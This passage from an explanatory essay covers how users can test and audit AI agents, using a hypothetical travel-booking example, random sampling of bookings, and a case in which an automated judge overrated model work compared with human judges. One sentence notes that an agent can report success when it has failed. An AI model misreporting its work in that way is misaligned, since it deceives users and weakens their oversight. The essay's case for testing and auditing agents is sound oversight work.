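Some expectations about trust in agents come from research on older automation. Studies of agents show what users approve, how often they interrupt, and what they say about their habits, but not whether one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it, as in the picture experiment, or whether people who stop using an agent stay away after it has improved. Both are likely, but the effects could be larger or smaller than with a pump or a picture aid. An agent can describe its mistake and redo the work, which might restore trust, but it can also report success when it has failed.

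Agents would be worth testing even without those older findings. A user may work for years with an agent that fails seriously once in 1,000 tasks and see no sign of it, but testers can run thousands of tasks in a week. They can also include dangerous situations on purpose, open files that a busy user would not, and repeat the tests when a new model arrives.

The tests should resemble the user's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

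Grace could do something similar on a small scale. She could give each new version of the agent the same 20 trips to plan, including awkward ones such as a connection between two airports in the same city, and compare the results. This resembles the active exploration that Hoffman recommends. She could also choose 30 of the 300 finished bookings at random and check every name, date, fare and refund rule. If 15 of the 300 contained hidden mistakes, she would have about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one. A quick look at all 300 might miss every one. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20 percent of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

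Tests can also mislead. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of human judges. The automated judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25 percent. It could not reliably operate the software needed to inspect the work, so it could miss problems like the fake bathroom picture. Like a user's experience, the automated judge had become outdated when the models changed. The center discovered this by having people judge the same projects.

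Tests also leave out much of what users know. Sixty-five percent of the developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, which was the most common reason. Grace knows that her lead actor refuses to fly and that the set designer needs a seat near the luggage rack. She would notice at once if the agent ignored either requirement, and could then add both to the trips she uses to test the next version.
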